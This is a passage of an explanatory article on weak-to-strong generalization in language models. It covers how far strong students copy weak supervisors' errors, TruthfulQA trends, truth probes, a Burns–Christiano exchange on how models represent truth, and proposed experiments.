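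The students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, and larger students recovered less of the gap. On predicting which chatbot response people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. Students did much better on the language questions when the loss included a term that rewarded confidence in their own predictions, even when those predictions contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this term raised the typical share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

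The students did copy some of their supervisors' errors. Suppose a supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A perfect student would agree with it on only those 60. A student that answers 54 of those 60 correctly, and 16 of the other 40, scores 70. It agrees with its supervisor on 78 questions, the 54 that both get right and the 24 that both get wrong. Agreement above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign of copying, and Burns and colleagues found it on every task. When the student was much stronger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell as it learned more of the supervisor's errors.

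Larger student models copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. If this also held for human errors, the problem would shrink as models became more capable.

The researchers gave two reasons why the result might not hold. First, nobody had trained the strong models to predict what weaker models say, but all language models learn to predict what people say, so human errors may be easier to imitate. Their initial experiments with artificial errors fit this concern, since the strong models did better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. Second, the strong models had probably seen text similar to the test questions during training, but nobody will have written down the answers to questions beyond human ability.

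They partly answered the second concern by using an old image classifier to supervise newer vision models that had never trained on labels. The newer models again did better than their supervisor. For the first concern, they suggested checking whether the results change when the supervisors are people, such as eight-year-olds supervising the strongest models.

### Whether stronger students keep resisting errors

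Later work explains why students resist errors but doesn't show that they always will. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compared 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where their predictions differed more from their supervisor's. The comparison corrected for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, since two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions.

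This suggests that a model gains most from human supervision where its mistakes differ from ours. A model that has learned a popular misconception from human text already makes the same mistake as its supervisors. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so replacing human supervisors with other models may help less than one would hope.

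The amount of training also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theoretical bounds that a strong model should not be trained for too long on weak labels. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a simple linear model in which student and teacher have equal capacity. The student does better than its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels, because it learns too little from fewer and inherits the teacher's errors from more.

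In another version, they gave the student more features than its teacher. Extra labels then helped in some conditions, once the student was large enough. They also cite a large study of language models in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. However, the errors in their own model come from random noise, unlike shared human misconceptions.

A forum post also called *Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025) argues that a strong enough student must eventually learn a weak teacher's errors. It compares the student to a computer imitating an old games console, which takes far more processing power to do exactly than the console itself had. On this view, the large students of 2023 may have copied fewer errors because they weren't yet large enough to imitate their supervisors well.

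The problem is worse with human supervisors, because pre-training already teaches a model to imitate people. The students in the 2023 experiments had to learn their supervisors' errors from the labels, but a language model supervised by humans may only need to use an ability it already has when it answers.

### The trend on TruthfulQA

An early result seemed to show the problem growing with model size. The 2021 paper by Lin, Hilton and Evans that introduced TruthfulQA reported that the largest models were generally the least truthful. A 6-billion-parameter model was 17% less truthful than a similar one with 125 million parameters. Larger models had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text and were more likely to repeat them.

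The trend didn't last. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the pre-trained GPT-4 was only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but that training on human feedback then improved it a lot. So the feedback did more to correct popular misconceptions than to reinforce them, at least where raters could recognise the truth or look it up. The questions and answers have also been online since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them.

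The trend also concerned only what models output, not what they represent. Cho and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of the two. On misconceptions, a probe trained with labels had a higher AUC than asking the model directly, by 0.36 for GPT-2, 0.39 for both GPT-2 Medium and Mistral-7B, and 0.30 for Qwen2-7B. These results show no sign that the gap is widening. But the four models are small and come from different developers, and the probes may have detected expert opinion.

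### What Burns and Christiano expected

In the comments on Burns's December 2022 post, Burns and Christiano discussed how models would represent the truth. Burns gave a probability of about 75% to 80% that either a superhuman language model would represent the truth of statements much as models already represented truth-like features, or developers could easily change a model so that it did. Most of that probability came from the second option, which might take only a suitable prompt or a small change to the model's training.

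Christiano gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would stay the simpler option for some time past human level. Burns guessed that Christiano might mean about 60%, and wasn't sure how much the two of them really disagreed.

Burns and Christiano were estimating slightly different things. Burns's estimate is about whether the model has a usable representation of truth, while Christiano's compares how hard it is to read that representation with how hard it is to work out whichever answer gives the lowest loss. Burns also expected a superhuman model to represent truth much as language models represent whether a review is positive. Christiano found it less clear why a model that understands things people don't would represent ordinary-language claims so simply, and he worried most about models whose training no longer ties their beliefs to human text.

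They still agreed on some points. Christiano thought that if truth has a very simple representation, other truth-like features shouldn't be a big problem. A linear probe is much simpler than a procedure for working out answers that look true, and he expected stricter consistency checks to rule out anything of intermediate complexity.

But neither simplicity nor consistency rules out a prediction of human belief that the model has already computed, so a search could return that prediction even if both estimates are right.

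### Observations that would separate the two views

The following predictions are inferences from the arguments. To test them, researchers would need models of several sizes trained in the same way, and questions that people get wrong but that have a reliable answer key.

| Measurement | If the problem grows | If it shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a label-free search on questions people get wrong | Stalls or falls as models improve, while accuracy on ordinary questions rises | Rises on both kinds of question |
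| Share of human supervisors' shared errors that students copy | Rises with the student's size | Falls, as it did with weak models as supervisors |
| Advantage of a complicated reader over a linear probe on facts that only the model knows | Widens | Stays small |
| Effect of changing a model's beliefs about its raters on its factual answers | Grows during training on ratings | Stays small |

The results could be mixed. For instance, larger pre-trained models might copy fewer human errors, but training on ratings might make each model depend more on its raters.

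Researchers don't have to wait for superhuman models to test whether models copy human errors. They could collect labels from people on questions where a misconception is common, fine-tune models of increasing size on those labels, and count how many of the errors each model repeats on new questions. They should also include random errors at the same rate for comparison. If larger models copied the misconceptions but not the random errors, that would support the warning that human errors are easier to imitate.
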